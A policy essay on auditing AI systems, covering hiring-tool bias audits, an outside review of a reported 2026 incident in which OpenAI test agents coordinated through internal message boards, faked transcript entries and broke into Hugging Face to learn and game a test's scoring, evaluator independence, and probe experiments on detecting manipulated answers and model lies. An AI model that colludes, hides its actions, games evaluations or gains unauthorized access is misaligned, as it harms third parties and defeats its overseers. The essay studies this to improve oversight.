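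Vendors and auditors in New York have used audits to reassure people about hiring tools, sometimes on weak evidence. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green. Gerchick and colleagues also describe an auditor that "passed" tools even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of how tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

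None of this shows how many people were misled. Job seekers probably weren't misled often, because they would have had to find the audits first. The Cornell students had training and still clicked through an average of 19 web pages per search for an audit report, often without finding one. Employers choosing a tool are more likely to have been misled, since vendors market to them directly, but nobody seems to have measured whether employers test a tool less after seeing an audit.

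Supporters of audits reply that the faults lie in the law's scope, the discretion it gives employers and its weak enforcement, all of which could be fixed. Wright and colleagues want the law to cover any system that turns data about job seekers into a simple score or ranking, whatever the employer says about how it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the agency before using a tool, and they call for published guidelines on when an auditor may declare a pass.

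The European audits support much of this reply. The regulator decided which services the law covered, and all 19 published reports. Auditors also gave negative opinions to clients that were paying them, which is evidence against the view that a paid auditor will always please the client. But the EU let platforms supply their own benchmarks, and stricter enforcement in New York would produce more audits without making applicants state their race.

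Poor drafting alone may not explain every disappointing audit law. Industry lobbying helped shape New York's definition of a covered tool, Gerchick and colleagues note, and the companies affected by the next law will lobby too. Supporters need to show that they could write a good audit law and that a legislature can pass it.

### Lessons for audits of frontier developers

New York's low publication rate is a poor guide to how frontier developers would respond to an audit law. Illinois covers developers based on their computing power and revenue, so a company can't avoid the law by describing its use of a model differently. Only a few companies qualify, and most are well known. A missing audit would therefore be much stronger evidence of a violation in Illinois than in New York, although the lack of a deadline for the auditor's report weakens that evidence.

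The New York employers subject to audits mostly lease their hiring tools, and often neither they nor their auditors can see a vendor's training data. An audited frontier developer built the model and keeps the records itself, so it can't say that another company has the evidence.

The problem with benchmarks does carry over to AI developers, since Illinois lets a developer choose the thresholds in its own framework. The problem with duties that never come up carries over too. A developer might promise to delay a release if a model proves able to help make a biological weapon. Until that happens, an auditor can confirm only that the company has a procedure, as X's auditor did. Auditors could ask the company to rehearse the procedure, which would at least show whether the people named in it knew what to do.

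Like New York employers, developers would also fear publishing evidence against themselves. Illinois makes them publish, but they could redact heavily or press the auditor to call a deviation immaterial. Audits might be more candid if companies had some protection when they reported a minor deviation and promptly fixed it. The Consumer Technology Association's request for a safe harbor in Illinois therefore had more merit than its other complaints, as long as it excluded serious or repeated violations. Attorneys general will also need staff who can read an audit critically, or they will miss violations, as New York's department did.

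The comparison with frontier AI audits is weakest on harm. A hiring tool makes thousands of decisions, which an auditor can count. Platforms handle so many posts that an auditor can check a sample, an approach that *Doing Audits Right* (2025) examines. Auditors have no such data on a catastrophe that has never happened, so outcomes will seldom show that a frontier audit was too lenient until it is too late. Nobody can undo an attack that kills 50 people, whereas a rejected applicant can sue and an employer can replace a biased tool.

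False assurance is therefore a more serious objection to frontier audits than to bias audits, even though compliance audits are meant to show less. A company that passes a compliance audit may advertise its model as "independently audited for safety". Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring any advertisement that mentions an audit to state what the auditor checked.

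## The outside review of OpenAI's Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. No law required OpenAI to let outsiders investigate, but it invited three researchers to its offices, and they published a detailed report in August. Opponents of mandatory audits can fairly cite this as evidence that companies will voluntarily allow outside investigations. However, OpenAI set the dates the researchers could study, limited them to seven agreed questions, and had the right to redact their report.

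### What the agents did

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to hack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. A flaw in the test made some tasks impossible, and agents given one of these often looked for a way to cheat. They discovered they could leave each other messages on an internal OpenAI system, and within days hundreds were cooperating. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11. OpenAI did not know what the agents were doing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

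OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The outside researchers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. The agents had found a way to produce the answers within hours, but they believed that OpenAI would check their records and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had never implemented that check.

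### Six days at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, proposed in late July that independent researchers investigate the most serious incidents of this kind, and it reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29. METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and a contractor, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, to OpenAI. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in their data, and they spent a total of six days there.

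The table summarizes their answers to the seven questions, from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release (about 95%) and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public (about 5%) |
| What were the agents told to do? | Hack a piece of software using one specified weakness and no other method |
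| What did they do, and when? | They set up their main message board on July 8, worked on ways to cheat, attacked Hugging Face on July 11 and mostly stopped on July 12 |
| What was their reasoning? | Many recognized that the attack was outside their task but hoped to learn how the test was scored |
| Did they try to hide their actions? | Yes. Over 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, all in small experiments |
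| Did they work together? | Yes. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be hacked in the intended way |

For the first four days, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of an intrusion. On the last visit they received nearly 1,200, selected by a simpler rule that covered almost every agent on the message board. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the researchers would have relied on about a fifth of the transcripts they eventually read, all chosen by the company's search. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing the extra visits, which it could have refused.

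### What the researchers could not find out

The researchers could not query the main model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own staff could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution after the break-in the model had led, but it meant the researchers could read about what the model had done but not test what else it might do.

OpenAI limited the review to June 26 through July 13. It chose these dates because a model first gained administrator access to the internal system on June 26, and the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. The dates are reasonable for studying the attack itself, but they meant the researchers could not investigate two other things OpenAI had disclosed: agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July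 13.

The outside reviewers also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's investigation and planned repairs. METR had proposed examining how such behavior arises in training, but the agreement left that out too. The public therefore learned from outsiders what the agents did but had to rely on OpenAI's account of why nobody stopped them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published the same day, covers the failed safeguards, and OpenAI engaged advisers including the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. METR's team did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

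Another problem, unrelated to OpenAI's terms, was the length of the transcripts. Many were millions of tokens (word fragments) long, too much for three people to read in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. A mandatory audit would face the same difficulty, even with a much larger team.

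The redactions seem to have weakened the review less than the limits on its scope did. METR's private report quoted agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model. Still, METR could describe the terms of its work, and it wrote that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those noted in the report.

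METR took no fee, though it accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits to run the analysis. It acknowledged in a footnote that it relies on good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting researchers in again. It wrote that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. Few auditors would be so frank, and the footnote is good evidence that an evaluator can feel pressure from a company that pays it no fee.

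### Why California did not require a report

According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), OpenAI did not have to report the breach as a critical safety incident under SB 53, because the law defines such incidents narrowly, in terms of death, bodily injury, and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation. Nobody was hurt when the agents broke into Hugging Face, and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic.

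The exclusion for evaluations is harder to apply because the agents were taking a test but attacked a real company that had no part in it. Bauer-Kahan's office was more cautious than Goyal and colleagues, calling the duty to report unclear.

A rule that requires reports mainly when harm occurs will miss most near misses, which offer lessons without the harm of a serious accident. US aircraft operators must report a failure of the flight controls even if the plane lands safely. An equivalent rule for AI would require a report whenever a model gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems, whether or not the model was being tested.

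In this case the public would probably have found out anyway, because the victim was another company and published its own account. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, no outsider would have been able to report what they did.

### Promises of editorial independence

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise about access, and the company said assessors should have "editorial independence". About a month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

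Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarizes the Reuters story, says that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, while OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information. The two companies may not have gotten the control they sought, but companies that had already decided on editorial independence should have had little to negotiate except the treatment of secrets.

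Protecting secrets is difficult because embedded evaluators, like an IVO's staff, could take what they learn to a competitor. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The restriction on working at another company seems reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organizations would tie up the few qualified ones. Having employees watch could do more harm, because an engineer with doubts about safety is unlikely to mention them in front of a colleague sent to listen.

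Facts that are both commercially valuable and relevant to risk are harder cases. If an AI company has found a way to speed up its research, the public has an interest in knowing how soon more dangerous models might arrive, but competitors would like to know how the company did it.

### METR's report on Anthropic

Anthropic soon had a similar case. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the six evaluators could publish their conclusions without a company veto. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

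Three weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could at least disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

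A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a December 4 letter, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused to supply the unredacted report or the missing information. White wrote that the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White acknowledged that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

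Anthropic's reason goes beyond self-interest. METR had found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. Publishing its methods would help other developers go faster. This is a good argument against publication, but a weaker one against letting a regulator or a legislative committee read the evidence in confidence. White's letter did not offer such access.

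Readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they cannot see. That is harder to do because METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR's access to Anthropic's private report did give the public information it would not otherwise have had. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of that report was less certain. Using figures available only in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that number, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

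### The evaluators' conditions

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four organizations that will work at the company: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Their protocols cover disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, "cool off" periods and publication.

The program is narrower than Altman promised. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will work under "scoped rules of access" for four months, studying whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts these restrictions with the "employee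 level" access Altman offered.

Evaluators had been setting out their own conditions since September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. It warned that the program might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions. In its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research insisted on "meta-transparency", its term for the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

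METR has a similar right at Anthropic. If METR had not used it, readers of the November report might have assumed they were seeing all the important evidence. But such a right only lets a reviewer tell readers that something is missing, and the company still decides what they can read.

Evaluators accept these limits partly because the usual alternative, getting a model shortly before its release, is worse. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. This is right, and it also applies to laws that require an assessment only before release. Those laws would not have covered the main model involved, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

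### The evaluators' own ties

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the companies, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The essay quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares an office building with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks the same rule would disqualify much of METR.

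METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and discloses the conflicts it cannot remove. It is funded by donations, so it depends less on any developer's money than an Illinois auditor would. But developers give it model access and computing credits, which it uses for both research and evaluations. Under Anthropic's stated criteria, an evaluator should not depend on the company financially or operationally, and it is debatable whether METR fully meets the operational condition.

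The field is small, so a strict rule against friendships would probably exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. Applying the rule separately to each assignment, as accountants do, would make more sense, because an evaluator with a partner at Anthropic could still take an assignment at OpenAI.

Companies' ability to revoke access is the more serious problem. METR's footnote on the Hugging Face review was about the risk that companies would stop inviting researchers in, and it did not mention friendships. Neither disclosure nor a ban on owning shares can remove that risk. State-assigned evaluators, as in California's proposed ASSURE Act, would remove it, because a company could not send them away.

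### Whether voluntary access is enough

Companies have done more without a mandate than their critics might have expected. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's study of the AI agents they use internally, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave the outside reviewers more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts and let them talk to nine of its researchers in some depth. The reviewers published their report four weeks after making the agreement. An auditor checking compliance with Illinois law might take longer and learn less about how AI agents behave.

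Mandatory reviews could also make employees less helpful. OpenAI's researchers answered questions during an unusually busy period, and METR found them forthcoming. If their answers could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would want to be present when they answered. Developers might also record less about incidents if they expected an investigator to demand the records. These risks are the best argument for relying on developers' goodwill.

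But voluntary access depends on what a company wants to show. OpenAI shared a lot of data about its agents but did not let the researchers judge its safeguards or its response, where it had the most to lose. Its pilot program is a smaller example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but concluded that the program did not meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. OpenAI had apparently replaced a strong promise with a weaker one, and nobody could hold it to the first. A voluntary system also does nothing about a developer that declines to take part.

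Voluntary cooperation doesn't make a mandate unnecessary, but it is a good reason to write one carefully. Legislators should avoid giving companies an excuse to do less, since a developer that had to pay for a narrow compliance audit every year might decide that it no longer needed outside reviews by METR.

A commenter on a forum post of the review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, suggested that investigators should have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. If companies would not agree to this, the commenter wanted the law to require it for incidents above a set level of severity.

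The NTSB decides what to investigate and can subpoena records. Manufacturers help it gather facts but don't write its conclusions. The board can publish a trade secret when that is necessary to protect health and safety, after giving the owner notice and a chance to comment. Courts cannot admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information.

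An investigator with these powers could have asked OpenAI for its training records from May, traced what the agents did in its systems after July 13, and questioned staff about why the company did not notice. The investigator might also have been able to run the main model in a sealed environment, unless that was too dangerous. Reading 1,300 enormous transcripts would still have been a problem.

A legal right to publish would probably change less than a right of access. An official reviewing METR's report on Anthropic might well have agreed that most of the redacted material should stay secret. But the official would have had no commercial interest in the decision, and could have restored any evidence whose value to the public outweighed its value to competitors. The FRONTIER Act's review of redactions in IVO reports would be a limited version of such a check.

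The commenter's severity threshold would keep everyday cooperation voluntary, so companies could still invite evaluators in on terms both sides accepted. But the threshold would have to consider what a model did as well as the harm it caused. A law that used SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident would have given investigators no clear right to examine the Hugging Face breach.

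## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

A developer has a stronger case for refusing an audit if the auditor would need many of its secrets. If auditors could learn enough from a model's answers to their questions, they would see little that a paying customer does not, and the property objection would be much weaker. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published experiments measuring how much an auditor gains from looking inside a model, compared with having more data or more computing power.

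### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is too limited for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts so many inputs that an auditor who can only try some of them may miss the few that make it fail. With white-box access, the auditor can use the model's internal calculations to search for those inputs. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability that the developer suppressed comes back.

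Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Asking it questions can reveal examples of pandering but can't show that it never panders. If the auditor looks inside the model and finds no trace of whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is much better evidence that the chatbot treats both groups alike.

Casper and colleagues also noted that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 using open models. This shows the value of seeing inside a model, but it also means an auditor can get some of the benefit without that access to the model under audit.

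*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defended black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it carries fewer risks than deeper access. It also argued that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice, which is true only if the company passes on the model's real answers. Sarah Cen, who co-wrote the paper, later worked on the 2026 experiments, which tested what happens when a company does not pass on the real answers.

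### Three simulated audits

Goyal and colleagues replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do one auditing job. They varied the probe's size, which stood in for computing power, the amount of data it had, and its level of access to the audited model. At the lowest level, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the model's confidence. Higher levels added the model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output.

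| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lie detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe had to work out | How far apart the model's average predictions are for two groups | Whether the developer passed on the model's answer to a different input | Whether a model's reply is a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
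| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

If a classifier approves 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of another, its fairness gap is 15 percentage points. For all but the smallest probes, more queries cut the average error in estimates of the gap by 4 to 10 points, while seeing inside the model cut it by only 1 to 3. One would expect this because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see.

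The result weakens the trade secret argument against bias audits such as New York City's. The auditors there mostly lacked reliable records of applicants' race and sex, which a vendor's source code would not have contained.

In the manipulation task, the developer cheats, for example by returning the model's approval of a similar applicant when an auditor submits a loan application that the model would reject. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how often it rated a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

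A probe given only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, however much data it had. Adding the model's confidence raised the score by 0.08 on average, adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the layer nearest the input raised it by another 0.05. The average with full access was therefore only about 0.69, though that includes probes with as few as one query per model. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

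How much access the auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a cruder version of the task, the developer substituted the most similar input that had the opposite result, without matching the model's confidence. These inputs tended to be borderline cases, and the probe detected nearly all of them from the confidence score alone. A more determined developer might also fabricate the hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues think that would be harder, but they did not test it.

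### Catching a language model in a lie

For the lie detection task, real language models answered questions about whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive the user. For example, when asked whether Bishkek is a city, Llama replied that it is a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction to lie.

With 3,000 transcripts, the largest probe scored an average of 0.86 from the text alone, 0.90 when it also had the probability the model assigned to each word of its reply, and 0.98 with one hidden layer. Adding five more layers raised the score only to 0.99. Making the probe 25 times larger never added more than 0.035.

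One layer gave nearly all the benefit of six, which is encouraging for companies that want to protect their secrets. The probes used only a summary of that layer. Goyal and colleagues averaged its values over the reply, then used random numbers to compress them from several thousand to 256. A company could perhaps give auditors a similar summary and keep the weights to itself. But the auditor would have to trust the company to calculate the summary honestly, and the experiments did not measure how much a competitor could learn from it.

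### Trading access for data

Goyal and colleagues present the trade-offs as level curves. Each curve joins combinations of access, data and computing power that produce equally good audits, just as a contour line on a map joins places at the same height.

On Mistral, for example, a probe that used word probabilities and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.883, while one that used a hidden layer and 180 transcripts scored 0.884. A company that refused to show the hidden layer could therefore offer about 2,800 more transcripts instead, with almost no loss of accuracy. Someone would have to determine whether each additional reply was a lie, which could be expensive.

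The exchange rate varies a lot between models. The table gives average scores for the largest probe.

| Model | Word probabilities, 3,000 transcripts | One hidden layer, 100 transcripts | One hidden layer, 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

Using 30 times as much data made up for the missing layer almost exactly on Gemma but fell far short on Qwen. A regulation that let every company substitute data for access at the same rate would therefore produce good audits of some models and poor audits of others.

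Nobody knows how much more an auditor could learn about a closed frontier model with each increase in access. Finding out would require someone to test the model at every level of access, including those the developer would prefer to refuse. The developer could run the tests itself, but it would have a conflict of interest.

### Where the probes failed

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and all the data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

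The most worrying of these other lies for a safety auditor occurs when a user who says they want to build a weapon asks a multiple-choice question, and the model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. A model that did this during a safety evaluation would look less dangerous than it was. In this test, the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing, but 0.74 on Qwen. On Llama, probes that saw only the text and word probabilities did better, at 0.57. The probes with more access may have learned details specific to the lies they were trained on.

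The experiments have other limits. The classifiers in two of the tasks had only five inputs each, and the lies came from a benchmark instead of ordinary use. Goyal and colleagues also trained the probes on examples labeled with the correct answers, which a real auditor might not have.

They describe each score as a lower bound, because a better method might achieve more with the same resources. Better methods could help either side of the argument. Better transcript analysis would reduce the need for internal access, while better interpretation of hidden layers would make that access more valuable.

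An auditor also can't use a probe to interview an engineer or read an incident report. The results apply to auditors who test models, but they provide little evidence about compliance audits like those in Illinois, where the secrets are mostly in documents.

In an earlier experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) planted an objective in a language model and had human teams with different levels of access look for it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, but a team that could only query the model did not.

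This result supports the case against black-box audits, but it comes from a single game, and the successful team had both the weights and the training data. If the team could have found the objective from the training data alone, it might not have needed the weights. That would do little to ease developers' concerns about access, since many of them also guard their training data closely.

### Four levels of assurance

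Brundage and colleagues derive the access an auditor needs from how confident the public needs to be in the audit. Each of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) includes the access granted at the levels below it.

| Level | Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited (weeks to a few months) | Queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning and word probabilities, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
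| AAL-2, moderate (months) | Part of the model's internal activity, samples of training logs and data, computing records, and interviews across the company | Careless safety work; cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high (several years) | White-box access to every model, all training data, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring tools; collusion among several parties |
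| AAL-4, very high (continuous) | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, and short-notice inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

After three weeks of testing, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-3 auditor might confirm that the company has carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size.

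In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year and to cost about $1 million or more per audit. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

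The property objection is weak against AAL-1, which requires companies to reveal few secrets. OpenAI's restricted review of the Hugging Face breach gave investigators even less access than AAL-1 in one respect, because they could not query the main model. But an AAL-1 auditor relies mostly on what the company says, so the audit is least useful to people who distrust the company. Higher levels would satisfy more of them, but require access to the training data, computing records and internal discussions that a competitor would most like to see.

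Each higher level increases every kind of access, but the experiments suggest that the access an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor measuring bias may need only AAL-1 access and plenty of data, while one who suspects the company of faking its answers needs to see inside the model from the start. Brundage and colleagues do say that access should be proportional to an audit's scope. A law that required AAL-3 for every audit would ignore that advice and expose secrets the auditor didn't need for some questions.

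### Ways to protect secrets during an audit

Auditors also have information to protect from developers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer who sees an evaluator's test questions could train its model on them. They compare this to what Volkswagen did when it programmed cars to recognize an official emissions test and behave differently during it. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.

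Evaluators usually query a model through the developer's own servers, so the developer can record every query. Some developers offer not to keep these records, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify that the developer had kept none. A good arrangement therefore has to protect both the developer's secrets and the evaluator's tests from the other party.

On-site inspection is the simplest way to protect a model's weights. Auditors work in a secure room at the company, on its computers, and take no files home. Nuclear inspectors already work this way, and Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them, from about 80 countries. Auditors could still reveal what they remember, and the company could learn their methods by monitoring its computers.

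Alternatively, a company could let auditors work remotely, through software that runs almost any analysis on the model without letting them copy it. Casper and colleagues warn that an auditor might still be able to reconstruct parts of the model from some combinations of weights and internal activity, and Bucknall and colleagues say that even word probabilities can reveal details of its design. The company would therefore want to refuse some requests, and someone independent would have to decide whether its reasons were good. In one version, auditors develop their tests on a mock model, and the company approves the code before running it on the real one. This protects the company well but lets it see every test.

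Secure computing could in theory let an auditor test a company's model without seeing its weights or showing the company the test questions. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a chip that can run a program without letting the machine's owner see the data inside. The questions and weights could both be loaded into the enclave, and only the score would come out. Brundage and colleagues report that the privacy group OpenMined has tested such a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. An earlier demonstration could run only standard benchmarks, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

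Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic alternative, let a company prove a statement about its model, such as its score on a test, without revealing the weights. Existing proposals assume that the company can see the whole audit, so they don't hide the auditor's questions from the company. A much easier step, which a company could take now, is to give each version of a model an arbitrary serial number. If auditors could verify the numbers, they could check that customers get the version that was tested, without the company revealing anything about how the model works.

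Companies can also limit how much they reveal by granting access in stages. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, 2026) proposes three levels, from queries with minimal information to full white-box access with comprehensive information. An auditor could start at the lowest level and move up only when a specific question can't be answered at the current one. This would keep many secrets out of the audit, but the audit would take longer, and a company that controlled each step could claim at any point that the auditor had seen enough.

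Confidentiality agreements, like protective orders in lawsuits, can protect information that the technology cannot. Companies planning a merger often go further and use "clean teams", whose members see the other side's confidential information but stay out of decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. An AI audit could also divide the work, with one auditor seeing the training data and another the computing records. A thief would then get less from any one auditor, but each auditor would also know less about the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about each part it examines and still reach the wrong conclusion overall. A lead auditor would have to combine the findings, and would learn a good deal in the process.

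These methods protect secrets only during the audit. They do not settle what an auditor may publish afterward, which was the subject of the negotiations Reuters reported in October 2026.

Auditors will remember what they learned, so a cooling-off period would help. Brundage and colleagues recommend one for people who move between auditors and developers. Because the field is small, they would let recent employees of AI companies work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions where a long waiting period would exclude too many people.

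Auditors could carry a developer's ideas to its rivals, but Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may pose a greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from each other. A rule against auditing two rivals at once would reduce the risk from auditors, but it would also prevent them from comparing companies. An auditor who has seen how several developers test their models is more likely to notice when one of them is not testing thoroughly.

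## xAI's lawsuit against California's training-data disclosure law

The safeguards for audits can't protect a trade secret that a company has to publish. On December 29, 2025, xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued to overturn AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets without paying for them and forces it to speak against its will. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, and xAI has appealed. The company would have a strong case if California demanded specific, valuable details, but a much weaker one against the general summaries that the state says it wants.

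### What developers must publish

AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites before offering a generative AI system to Californians or substantially updating one. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), this requirement covers systems released since January 2022, and each summary must address 12 categories of information.

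*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists what the law requires developers to disclose. A developer must name the sources or owners of its datasets, describe the kinds and approximate amount of data they contain, and explain what the data does for the system. It must say whether it bought or licensed the data and whether the data includes personal information or material protected by intellectual property rights. It must also disclose when it collected the data, whether and why it cleaned the data, and whether it used synthetic (computer-generated) data.

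The law exempts some security, aviation and defense systems but not small companies, so a start-up must publish the same summary as OpenAI. It has no exemption for trade secrets and no procedure for redacting them, unlike the audit law in Illinois. It also sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably sue violators under its general unfair competition law.

AB 2013 does not say how detailed a high-level summary must be. OpenAI's summary lists broad sources such as public material, data from partners, information from users, and synthetic data. xAI has posted a similar summary while suing over the requirement. An illustrator could not learn from either summary whether the company had trained on her drawings. If such a summary satisfies the law, it is hard to see what secret xAI has lost. But California could later decide that the summary is inadequate, and the law's phrase "sources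 or owners" could support a demand for names.

### When publication takes property

To win under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, a company has to show that its information is property and that publishing it would be a taking.

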